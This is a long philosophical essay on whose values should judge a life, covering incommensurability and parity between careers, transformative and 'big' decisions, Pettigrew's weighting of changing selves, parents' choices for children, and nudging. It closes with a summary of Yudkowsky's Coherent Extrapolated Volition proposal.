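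On an objective theory of well-being, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. One common kind of objective theory lists these goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. An informed judge could still help us find out which lives go better, but her preferences wouldn't make them better. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two views: an ideal judge might value something because she recognises that it is valuable, or it might be valuable because she would value it. The answer depends on how we build the judge only on the second view.

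If the first view is right, several of the objections become much less serious. Velleman's many ways of informing the child are imperfect ways of measuring the same thing. Order effects are measurement errors, and a judge who says that the child would be better off dead may be wrong. When the composer and the mathematician disagree about which life would be best for the child, one of them can be right without a further standpoint to make it so. We might not need informed judges at all. Torekp suggests working out what informed people respond to, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and then looking for those things in the lives directly.

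The answer would still be hard to find. We can check a watch against the sun, but we could check the composer's judgment of music only against the judgment of other people, whose paths have shaped them too. A list of goods doesn't avoid this problem, because the composer and the mathematician could accept the same list and still disagree about how much each good counts.

Rosati's question about why the child should care also remains. Campbell sees nothing absurd in saying that an addict who was forced to stop is better off in dignity or autonomy, even if he never appreciates it. It is harder to believe that composing would be best for a child who would hate every hour of it, however beautiful the music. An objective theory can avoid that result by including enjoyment in its list of goods, but then the answer again depends partly on what each path would lead her to enjoy.

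There may also be no complete ranking to find. The facts about value could settle that each of the four careers is better than an early death from drink without settling which career is best. A judge who knew all four lives perfectly would then be unable to say which was best, though not because she lacked any information.

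## Whether good lives can be neither better, worse nor equal

If the four careers have no complete ranking, then value is unlike height. Of any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in the 1980s that two good things can be such that neither is better and they are not equally good. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells his example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either.

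### One more theorem

Suppose an onlooker has listened to all four adults and thinks that the mathematician's life is neither better nor worse than the composer's. The two lives might then be exactly equal. To test this, the onlooker imagines a slightly better life in mathematics, which differs from the first only in that she proves one more good theorem. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Neither the mathematician's life nor the composer's is better than the other.
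2. The improved mathematician's life is better than the original one.
3. The improved mathematician's life is still not better than the composer's.
4. So the original mathematician's life and the composer's were not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. If a life in mathematics and a life in music were equally good, one more theorem would make the mathematical life better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, so the two lives weren't equally good.

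Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses the example of a career in philosophy and a legal career that pays an extra $1,000. In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection of papers, Andersson and Herlitz call it the most influential argument for incommensurability. They use that word for any case in which neither option is definitely better and the two aren't definitely equal, whatever the explanation.

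The four adults would reject the first premise, since each thinks one life is clearly better. The argument therefore relies on an onlooker's judgement, which could be wrong. But if the onlooker is right, no single score for each life can be correct. If the mathematician's life is worth 90 and is neither better nor worse than the composer's, the composer's life must also be worth 90. A theorem that raised the mathematician's life to 91 would then make it the better life. This is a problem for Bykvist's diagonal rule, which compares the lives using one score for each.

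### Perhaps one life is better and nobody can tell

The simplest explanation is that one life is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the onlooker doesn't know which. This requires no relation between lives beyond better, worse and equal. It also explains why the extra theorem doesn't settle the comparison, since an onlooker who thinks composing could be anything from far worse to far better than mathematics will still be unsure after one more theorem.

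Chang replies with a case in which nothing seems left to find out. You taste a sharp coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not than the coffee. You are normally the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what you could have missed.

Nobody has that kind of authority over how good a whole life would be. For harder comparisons, Chang imagines a committee that studies everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and isn't merely undecided. But no onlooker has studied the four lives as thoroughly, so there is still a serious possibility that onlookers just don't know how the lives compare.

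### Incomparable, or on a par

Raz thought that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. This follows from the small-improvement argument if two things can only be better, worse or equal to each other. Andersson and Herlitz also describe his view that some relationships partly consist in a refusal to trade. Someone who would put a price on an evening with their spouse is missing something about marriage. A composer might similarly refuse to say how many theorems a quartet is worth, but her refusal wouldn't show that no comparison holds.

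Chang objects that very different things are often easy to compare. Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor, whom she names Talentlessi, although one worked with sound and the other with stone.

Chang builds a further argument on this point. Applied to the careers, it starts with a hopeless composer whose life is clearly worse than the mathematician's, and therefore comparable with it. We improve this life in tiny steps, each in one respect only, such as slightly better tunes or a slightly warmer friendship, until it matches the successful composer's life. If no step this small can make a comparable life incomparable, the successful composer's life is also comparable with the mathematician's. But by the small-improvement argument, it is neither better nor worse than the mathematician's, nor equal to it. Chang concludes that things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being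 on a par.

Chang's argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that "comparable" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that Chang's argument illicitly depends on this vagueness.

Chang also allows an exception. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and we call an outcome better only if someone gains and nobody loses. If the numbers stand for two people's well-being, the outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than the first, so here a small improvement does make incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore restricts her argument to cases in which we can trade one consideration off against another. Anyone who thinks theorems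 and quartets are incomparable will probably deny that we can trade them off, so her argument is unlikely to persuade them.

### Is "better" vague?

John Broome explains the pattern by vagueness rather than by incomparability or parity. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he argues that "better" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. We can make a vague word precise in various ways, for instance by choosing the number of hairs below which a man counts as bald. A statement is definitely true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise.

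We might make "better life" precise by fixing how much discovery counts compared with beauty. If the mathematician's life is better on some acceptable weightings and the composer's is better on others, neither is definitely better. With one more theorem, the mathematician's life would be better on slightly more weightings, but usually not on all of them. On Chang's view, it is false that the composer's life is better than the mathematician's, while on Broome's it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

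Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for parity or incomparability. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if A is definitely not better than B, and it is unclear whether B is better than A, then B is definitely better. If parity had vague boundaries, there would be cases at those boundaries where only one of these comparisons is settled, and the principle rules them out.

Broome now accepts Elson's counterexample to the principle. A tourist cares only about whether a country is large. Ireland definitely isn't large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, which would require France to be definitely large. Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, and Elson defends the vagueness view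 without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Broome's main argument is now about people who change their minds. Suppose the child is offered a place to study music and a place to study mathematics with a generous grant, and takes music. The next day she swaps it for mathematics without the grant. She ends up with something definitely worse than mathematics with the grant, which she could have had. If mathematics and music are on a par, it is hard to say what she did wrong, because she never turned down a better option. If "better" is vague, one of her two choices was wrong, even if nothing determines which. This is because, however we make the word precise, either mathematics with the grant was better than music, or music was better than mathematics without it.

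Chang, in the same collection, denies that the woman must have made a mistake. People change direction in life, and often lose something by doing so. Broome's verdict seems right for someone who wavers overnight. Chang's is more attractive for someone who returns to mathematics after ten years in music, but by then the person's values and options have also changed, so the case isn't a clean test of the two theories.

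Chang's other objection is that tossing a coin wouldn't settle whether the composer's life is better than the mathematician's, though it can settle borderline cases of a vague term. If we had to sort men into bald and not bald, we could toss a coin for the borderline ones, and there would be nothing left to argue about. A defender of vagueness might say that we object to the coin only because so much depends on the answer. Chang replies that we would also object if a teacher tossed a coin to decide which of two children's finger paintings was more beautiful, even though very little depends on that.

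### Preferences that are permissible

To say that two lives are on a par is, so far, mostly to say what they are not. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, gives a positive account. Building on an idea from the philosopher Joshua Gert, he defines what is better in terms of which preferences are rationally permissible. Let K be the set of all permissible rankings of some options, including rankings with gaps in them. Then:

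- x is better than y if every ranking in K puts x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every ranking in K ties them.
- x and y are on a par if one ranking in K puts x above y and another puts y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if every ranking in K leaves a gap between them, neither tying them nor putting one above the other.

Someone comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no attitude. Any combination of these four responses might be permissible, as long as at least one is, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two options.

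The next table turns the four adults' earlier ratings into rankings. It adds the improved life in mathematics and a wretched life, in which the child drinks herself to death at thirty.

| Rank | Mathematician | Philosopher | Engineer | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improved mathematics | Philosophy | Engineering | Composing |
| 2 | Mathematics | Improved mathematics | Improved mathematics | Philosophy |
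| 3 | Engineering | Mathematics | Mathematics | Improved mathematics |
| 4 | Philosophy | Composing | Composing | Mathematics |
| 5 | Composing | Engineering | Philosophy | Engineering |
| 6 | Early death from drink | Early death from drink | Early death from drink | Early death from drink |

Suppose K contains exactly these four rankings. Any two of the original careers are on a par, because the adult in each career prefers it to the other. Improved mathematics is better than mathematics, because all four adults rank it higher. But improved mathematics is still on a par with composing, because the composer prefers composing to both. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and all four adults have permissible preferences.

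Rabinowicz's use of whole rankings avoids a problem with Gert's rule. Gert gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference, and called one option better only if its lowest value was above the other's highest. In the earlier ratings, the mathematician's life scored between 35 and 90. If the extra theorem adds a point for every judge, the improved life scores between 36 and 91. These ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule the improved life isn't better, even though every judge prefers it.

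The choice between parity and incomparability also matters to the adults in the model. If the careers are on a par, each adult may prefer their own, but if the careers are incomparable, no preference between them is permissible and all four adults are being unreasonable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how to add vagueness to a model of this kind.

But the model doesn't specify which rankings belong in K. The careers were on a par because K included all four rankings. Someone who thought only the composer's ranking was reasonable would conclude that composing was best. Rabinowicz also assumes that people are familiar with the options they rank, and says that without this familiarity, having any preference might be irrational. The composer has never lived as a mathematician, so she may not meet his condition.

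Harman's young mother reasonably prefers a life that she grants was not the better one. This is another difficulty for Rabinowicz, because by his definition the other life wasn't better if her preference is permissible. He notes that this kind of analysis has to exclude some preferences, such as those people have reason to hold only because holding them is useful. He would presumably have to exclude preferences that come from attachment too. The composer's love for her own friends and quartets would then be no evidence that her life is on a par with the mathematician's.

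### The trouble with "much worse"

How far the four adults are mistaken in calling the other paths much worse depends on why the lives resist ranking.

| Explanation | Is the composer's life better than the mathematician's? | The composer's claim that mathematics would have been "much worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Perhaps, but we can't tell | May be true |
| Incomparability | No | False |
| Parity | No | False |
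| Vagueness | Not definitely | Not definitely true |

Rabinowicz can permit opposing preferences because he treats a preference as a disposition to choose, not as a belief that one thing is better. He criticises a model of Chang's that treats opposing *evaluations* of options on a par as legitimate, asking how it can be legitimate to judge one option better if neither is. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz reinterprets preference to meet objections to his earlier model. As Broome describes the new version, to prefer one thing is to favour it more, which is still not a belief that it is better.

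The strength of the adults' opinions is easier to explain. Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on incommensurability and judicial reasoning, argues that even a large improvement to one option may not make it the uniquely correct choice. If that is right, lives on a par needn't be nearly equal. A mathematician could reasonably turn down both an ordinary life in music and a brilliant one. She might well call the ordinary one much worse than her own, but the strength of her preference doesn't measure a difference in value. Anyone who uses parity to defend what the four adults want has to reject what they believe about the other lives.

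### Committing to a path

The adults would be closer to the truth if choosing a path could make it better. Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, asks why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street while others have most reason to teach or go scuba diving. She doubts that facts about their psychology and surroundings explain this. She thinks people can sometimes make something a reason for themselves through an act of will.

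Chang's paper *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will* develops the idea through romantic love. If you promise to meet someone for lunch, an existing rule about keeping promises gives you a reason to go. Chang thinks committing yourself to a partner is different, because the commitment itself is the source of your new reasons.

When options are on a par, she says, a person can commit to one or drift into it. Two students might both choose the conservatoire because they enjoy playing. One drifts in, while the other commits to a life in music and so gains a reason she didn't have before. Broome points out that the same idea applies to values. Composing might then become better for the second student than mathematics, though the two were on a par when she chose.

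Her commitment to music could make the composer right that music is now the better life for her, but not that mathematics would have been much worse. She could have committed herself just as firmly to mathematics, which would have improved that life in the same way, so a fair comparison has to count commitment in both lives.

The standard worry about such views is that they allow bootstrapping. *The Bootstrapping Objection* (Piller 2013) explains that if attitudes were reasons, we could make anything rational just by acquiring the right attitude. A child with no ear for music could make going to the conservatoire sensible by being determined to go. Piller argues that the objection fails in all its versions. Chang's account of hard choices also limits the danger, because commitment settles a choice only between options that are already on a par, and the child's options probably aren't.

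It is less clear how an act of will could create a reason even then. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that such powers seem mysterious. In *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Schaab (2019) argues that Chang's account can't explain how a commitment has real force if it is only an act of will. If the composer's will created the reason, perhaps her will could also cancel it on a bad morning. Schaab suggests that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable, and so become obligated to themselves.

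### Lives that are worse than all four

Parity among the four careers doesn't put every life on a par with them. In the table, an early death from drink is worse than every other life because all four adults rank it last. A bad version of one career can rank below a good version of another, as Talentlessi ranks below Mozart. Forty miserable years of writing failed symphonies could be worse than the mathematician's life, even if the successful composer's life is on a par with the mathematician's. Two lives can also both be on a par with the composer's without being on a par with each other, as the two lives in mathematics show. How bad a life has to be before it is worse than all four is probably vague, even if Chang is right about the successful careers.

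The wretched life stays at the bottom only because the table leaves out how the person living it would rank the lives. After ten years of heavy drinking, she might rank her own first. If K contained every ranking that some path could produce, her life would be on a par with the other five. To exclude her ranking, we need a reason to count the composer's as permissible and hers as not. The reason can't be that the composer approves of her own life, because the drinker does too.

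## How to choose before your values have formed

Somebody has to decide about the piano lessons long before anyone could settle whether the four careers are on a par. A better theory of what makes a life good would help, but that person would still have to choose whether to go by the child's tastes at eight or those of an adult who may never exist.

### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that the usual theory of decisions doesn't cover choices like this. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared the theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's blog post *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) gives writing a shopping list as an example of a middle-sized decision, because shoppers know what they like and roughly what it costs. Its example of a small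 decision is taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf, where there is nothing to weigh up. Big decisions are a problem for the theory because they change the beliefs and desires that people would use to make them.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985), an early version of the essay, includes an example close to Kaarel's, in which someone talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician chooses between them early in life. She calls the choice *opting* if it meets four conditions. It will probably change the person's beliefs and desires abruptly. They can't reverse it, or can do so only with enormous sacrifice. They know all this when they choose. And the life they turned down continues to matter to them, so the pianist may go on measuring her success against the career in mathematics she gave up.

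People who *convert* also know that they are about to change their lives, but they feel they have no real alternative and usually come to see their old life as wrong. *Drifters* make a series of small decisions without noticing that these add up to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit mentions a study of lawbreakers who moved into a life of crime step by step, without ever deciding to.

Most children probably drift into a way of life without deciding on it. The future composer agrees to another year of piano and then to a summer course, and by eighteen she is a musician. She couldn't apply a theory of big decisions because she didn't know she was making one. Her parents may have noticed that she was, which is one reason to ask how parents should choose.

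On the usual view, choosing rationally means picking whatever best serves your desires, given your beliefs. An opter reasons from one set of beliefs and desires and then lives with another. She can't adopt the new set early, because she doesn't know what it will be like. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, quotes Ullmann-Margalit's description of opting as "a gamble on one's future self". Ullmann-Margalit also tells of a man who put off having children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks how anyone could tell whether he had opted rightly, and on whose behalf they would be answering.

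She doesn't conclude that opters are irrational, because that would require a rational method that they failed to follow. She leaves open whether they can at least be reasonable, and suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry, and a professor with an offer from abroad might first teach there for a term.

Taking small steps is good advice for a child who can try the piano for a year, but people also drift by small steps. Unlike a drifter, a careful chooser stops after each step to ask whether to go on, though she answers with tastes that the last step has already changed. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. A child who gives up the piano at nine can start again at ten, but someone who first takes it up at twenty-five will probably never play like someone who began at six.

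Ullmann-Margalit also argued that nobody can justify their most basic values, because any reason they gave would come from those same values. Ben-Menahem replies that people's values aren't organised like a set of axioms. Most people who lost faith in communism or in life on a kibbutz first saw and disliked its results, and only then began to doubt the ideas behind it. A music student might likewise notice that she never sees her friends any more, and mind this because of values she has always had. So she can criticise a path from within, but only once she is far enough along it to see what she is losing.

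The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests in *Deciding to Opt* (2023) that people facing such choices should ask what would make their lives better, rather than what would satisfy their preferences. He thinks pleasure, purpose and "psychological richness", which includes experiences that challenge a person's values, all matter. His question seems better, but the four adults might weigh these goods differently, as they might with any such list.

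### Choosing what you cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul made such choices a popular topic with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her main cases are experiences that both teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Transformative Experience" gives the example of falling in love, which can change a person's plans and which people and activities they prefer.

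Paul's target is expected utility theory, which tells you to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To do this sum, you need a value for each outcome as well as a probability.
2. In a choice such as whether to have a child, the value that matters depends on what the outcome would be like for you.
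3. If you have never had that kind of experience, you can't know what it would be like.
4. So you can't give the outcome a value, and you can't do the sum.

Not knowing what you will value is worse than ordinary uncertainty. A gambler who doesn't know which horse will win still knows what £100 is worth to her, but a child who wonders about becoming a composer may have a fair idea of her chances and still not know what being one would be worth to her. Paul also raises Ullmann-Margalit's problem, since the child's preferences before and after the change may conflict.

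Paul keeps expected utility theory but proposes that we choose by asking whether we want to *discover* what the new life, with its new preferences, would be like. Someone who can't tell how much they would enjoy being a parent may still know whether they want to find out.

The proposal works best when one option is to stay as you are. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can keep the life they know or discover a new one. The eight-year-old can't stay as she is, and each of the four careers would be a discovery, so a general wish for discovery gives her no reason to choose one over another. If she would rather discover music than engineering, she must already have some idea of what makes music worth discovering.

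Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that the problem arises. Her example is Mike May, who had been blind for 43 years when an operation partly restored his sight. Before the operation he couldn't know what seeing would be like, but he could have guessed at the possibilities. Chang's invented odds are 50 per cent that it would thrill him, 35 per cent that it would confuse and depress him, and 10 per cent that it would scare him. He had felt all these things before, so he could have given each a rough value and calculated the expected value of the operation.

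Her other main objection is that such choices are mostly about things other than what an experience feels like. May could expect sight to bring him closer to his wife and children and make him less dependent on other people, and he could already value those things while blind. Chang also finds it odd to think of having a child as a way to learn about having one.

Both replies convincingly answer the claim that people can't value a new kind of life at all. As Chang says, anyone can tell that having a child would be better than being skinned alive. But the child's four careers are much closer in value. If she can only work out that composing would be worth somewhere between 40 and 95 to her, and engineering somewhere between 50 and 85, she can do the calculation and still not know which to choose. Chang would allow her to treat the two as roughly equal or on a par. That makes either choice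 rational, but it gives her little more help in choosing than Paul did.

Chang says you should choose by your present preferences, after taking account of what you expect to prefer later. She calls this the default answer to the question of which preferences to use. If you don't want children and then learn that many reluctant parents end up delighted, this may or may not lead you to prefer the risk of having them, because how much your future preferences matter depends on what you care about now.

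Choosing by your current preferences suits an adult better than a child. An eight-year-old may care very little about what she will want at fifty, but nobody would think that settles the choice. She may not even have a view about careers to start from. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) consider whether even adults facing a transformative choice have any preferences to decide by.

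### Counting the child and the adult

Richard Pettigrew would count both. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, says that he had struggled for more than a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. The present self chooses for all of them and should give their values some weight. His rule can be written as

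V(a) = Σ_z Cr(z|a) Σ_t α_t u_t(az).

The symbols mean the following:

- a is an option, and V(a) is its overall value.
- z is one way things might turn out, including how the person's values would develop.
- Cr(z|a) is how likely the person now thinks z is, supposing that she chooses a.
- t is a time in her life, and so picks out one of her selves.
- u_t(az) is how highly her self at time t rates the outcome in which she chooses a and z happens.
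- α_t is the weight she gives that self. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

The inner sum averages her selves' ratings of a single outcome. The outer sum multiplies each average by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

The rule uses values from her whole life but only her present beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and sensible present beliefs already reflect whatever she knows about what she will believe later. If no set of values is correct, her selves share no such aim for their values, and a future self could fairly complain if the chooser ignored what that self wanted.

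Suppose the child, who likes bridges, rates the four lives 55, 50, 70 and 50 at age eight. The adults rate their own lives 90, 80, 85 and 95, as before. To keep things simple, suppose also that she is certain how each path would turn out and has only two selves, one a child and one an adult. If the child's weight is w, the adult's is 1 − w.

| Life | Child's rating | Adult's rating of own life | Score if w = 1/2 | Score if w = 1/5 |
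|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician's | 55 | 90 | 72.5 | 83 |
| Philosopher's | 50 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| Engineer's | 70 | 85 | 77.5 | 82 |
| Composer's | 50 | 95 | 72.5 | 86 |

Engineering beats composing if

70w + 85(1 − w) > 50w + 95(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 1/3. So if the child's present tastes get more than a third of the weight, she should become an engineer, and if they get less, a composer. At exactly a third, the two tie at 80. Mathematics never comes first. It overtakes composing only when w is above a half, and by then engineering is ahead of both.

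Pettigrew averages opinions over the stages of one life, not over the four adults in the earlier comparison. The mathematician's low opinion of composing doesn't count against composing, because she wouldn't exist if the child became a composer. If the child's weight is zero, Pettigrew's rule gives the same ranking as Bykvist's diagonal rule. Pettigrew's rule still needs a common scale, which now has to cover the child as well as the adults.

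Real children are much less certain how things will turn out, and that uncertainty can matter as much as the weights. Keep w at 1/5, and suppose that a child who studies music might become a disappointed composer. She now rates that life 20, and the disappointed composer would rate it 40, so it scores 36. The successful composer's life scores 86, and engineering, if she is sure to succeed at it, scores 82. Music is the better choice only if her chance of success is above 92 per cent.

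### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, says that the person choosing decides how much weight to give each of her selves, within limits. She should normally give every self some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. She may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to the future selves whom the decision affects most. Beyond that, she may favour the selves she identifies with, or spread the remaining weight as equally as she can.

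These considerations support different choices for the child. Her career will affect her far more as an adult than as a child, which suggests giving her childhood tastes a low weight. If every year from eight to eighty counted equally, and her tastes changed once, at eighteen, her childhood tastes would have a weight of 10/72, or about 0.14, and she should compose. But an eight-year-old can hardly recognise herself in any fifty-year-old, and if she favoured the self she identified with, she would become an engineer.

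Asking which tastes she would rather have may not settle the matter, because such higher-order preferences often change along with the others, as Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. The child may want to be someone who loves bridges, but if she becomes a composer, she may be glad that she isn't.

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022), Susanne Burri objects that the rule gives little practical guidance, because rationality requires only that the weights given to different selves add up to one. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, but knows that in retirement he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando can reasonably favour his present self, to whom he is psychologically closer, and so commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda,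 who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit the money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to argue that Fernanda should instead give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better.

Pettigrew could accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But a rule that fits either answer can't help Fernanda choose between them. In the child's case, the threshold of one third is exact, but the rule doesn't determine which side of it she should be on. Burri recommends the book anyway, because she thinks no work in decision theory could do much better.

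Pettigrew himself discusses a more technical difficulty, which is that an option's score can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Composing might win if "becoming a composer" is a single outcome and lose if we divide it into writing for films and writing for string quartets. His answer is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. An adult choosing a pension can perhaps come close to this, but the child can't, because she could learn some of what the composer will care about, such as how a late quartet delays its last chord, only by taking that path.

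The rule also matters only if values change. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who joins the police knowing that recruits nearly always become more conformist. As evidence he cites a study by Bardi and colleagues, but the police trainees in that study showed no significant change. A recruit whose values stay the same can use ordinary expected utility theory without the weights.

### When parents choose

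An eight-year-old doesn't really set weights. Her parents decide whether to pay for the piano, and they have already influenced her ratings. If she gives engineering a 70, that may be because her father builds bridges and takes her to see them.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay that children have a right to an open future. Adults have a right to choose their own work and religion, but young children can't yet use such rights. Feinberg thought that parents and others hold these rights in trust until the child grows up, and can violate them before then. A baby can't walk, but anyone who cut off its legs would already have violated its later right to walk where it likes. Parents who never taught their daughter to read would similarly violate her later right to choose a career.

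One of his cases concerned Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school at about fourteen. The US Supreme Court allowed this in 1972. The children would miss only a year or two of school, but that might make it harder for them to leave the farm.

Feinberg noticed a puzzle in his own view. Parents who insist that their daughter practice music for an hour a day, saying she will thank them when she is older, are helping to create the adult whose consent they invoke. She may thank them if she becomes a musician, but she might also have thanked them for raising her to be an engineer. They can't just aim at whatever will be good for her either, because that depends partly on which interests they encourage. She can't avoid the problem by forming her own character from scratch, because she would already need a character to make that choice.

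His answer was that a child helps form herself from the beginning. She is born with a temperament and some aptitudes, and her choices shape her more and more as she grows. Parents can watch what she is drawn to and help her with it. That is sensible advice if a child has one clear inclination, but the child in Kaarel's example seems to have four.

The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in a 2003 article that keeping a child's future open has disadvantages and is never neutral. A child with ten free hours a week could spend two and a half hours each on music, mathematics, debating and model bridges. That would keep all four careers open, but she might never get far enough in any of them to find out what is good about it. She would also miss the pleasure of being absorbed in one thing.

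Sampling also shapes a child's tastes. Someone who tried many activities as a child may grow up to like variety and think a life spent on string quartets narrow. By keeping her options open, her parents gave her a fifth standpoint from which to judge the four careers.

Mills seems right that no upbringing leaves every path equally open, though some upbringings close far more paths than others. Reading and arithmetic help with all four careers, while leaving school at ten to practise the violin would help with one and make the other three much harder. Feinberg's right to an open future is therefore a good reason not to take a child out of school, but it doesn't help parents decide on something like whether to buy her a piano.

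### Approval that the choice itself produces

Governments face Feinberg's puzzle when they try to influence what adults choose. A *nudge* changes how people see a set of options without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria lists its healthiest dishes first. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off, as judged by themselves. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) found that this test can be ambiguous, because people might be content with the results of either of two nudges, or a nudge might produce the preferences by which they later judge it.

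Paul and Sunstein later developed the second problem. Suppose the government nudges a man who doesn't want children into adopting one. He comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes the test. But his approval can't by itself justify the nudge, because the nudge caused it. Harman's fourteen-year-old would make much the same mistake if she decided to have a baby on the grounds that she would later be glad she did.

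The obvious fix is to ask people both before and after the change. Pettigrew tries this on two cases, using numbers to represent how highly the man rates each life at each time.

| Case | Before: child-free life | Before: parent's life | After adopting: child-free life | After adopting: parent's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

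The happy parent preferred to be child-free beforehand, so the nudge now fails, as it seems it should. But the unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so the nudge passes, even though it takes him from a life he would rate 120 to one he rates 12. Bykvist's emigrant raised the same problem, because she preferred one life whichever she led.

Pettigrew himself would ask at both times, but using the weighted averages from his rule. Suppose the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight before the decision. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, against 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew concludes that this nudge is legitimate after all, provided the man would still favour it afterwards.

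This handles the unhappy parent well, but only partly meets Paul and Sunstein's objection. The happy parent's nudge passes the first stage because of the 128, which is the approval the nudge would produce. With these numbers, the nudge fails only if the man gives his present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. An intervention that people had firmly opposed could therefore pass if it made them like their new lives enough. Pettigrew can reply that the weights are the man's own, and he may give very little to a self he finds alien. But unless that self is abhorrent, he owes it some weight, and even a small weight is enough for the nudge to pass if the approval is strong.

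Pettigrew is stricter about nudging people who haven't set their weights. The government would need strong evidence that these people would have chosen weights that favoured the nudge. Otherwise it would be using its power to shape what citizens want, which he compares to party propaganda in schools.

Parents can't meet this standard, because there is usually no fact about what weights an eight-year-old would set. They also have more power over her than a government has over an adult. Callard's music student at least enrolled in the class herself. Parents can't avoid using their power, because they help to form a child's tastes whether they never mention music or make her practise every day.

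Parents can still learn something from a child's later approval if they ask whether it depended on their choice. Adults who learned to read as children are glad they did, and adults who never learned usually wish they had. This agreement is better evidence for teaching a child to read than a pianist's gratitude is for piano lessons, since many people who never had lessons don't miss them. Even such agreement isn't proof, as the unhappy parent shows, so parents also have to ask how much the child would like the life she ended up with. If she would be equally content as an engineer or a composer, they might as well choose the lessons she enjoys now.

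## Whether a civilisation's values would converge

Unlike the child, humanity has no parents to make choices for it. But its values will also change as people learn, argue and build things, and whoever judges the result will hold values that came out of the same history. The four careers are puzzling only because the four adults disagree. If every civilisation that thought for long enough came to value the same things, the people in its possible futures would not disagree in this way.

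Kaarel guessed that long reflection in the two sealed rooms would end in disagreement. That would be path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order and circumstances of the steps as well as the starting point.

### Growing up together

The best-known plan that relies on at least some agreement comes from work on AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asked what people should have a superintelligent AI do, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He didn't trust anyone to write it a list of moral principles, because the authors might be wrong and leave no way to correct the mistake. The AI would instead predict what people would want if they were better placed to decide, and would act where their wishes agreed. His definition changes people in four ways:

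- They would know more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B.
- They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, that wish doesn't count.
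- They would have "grown up farther together".

Yudkowsky included the last clause because he doesn't want the AI to predict who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People become who they are partly by living with others, and he hopes that this tends to make them nicer. The clause rules out Kaarel's sealed rooms but not path dependence. People who grow up together may agree because they have influenced one another, and a second run of the same society might agree on something else.

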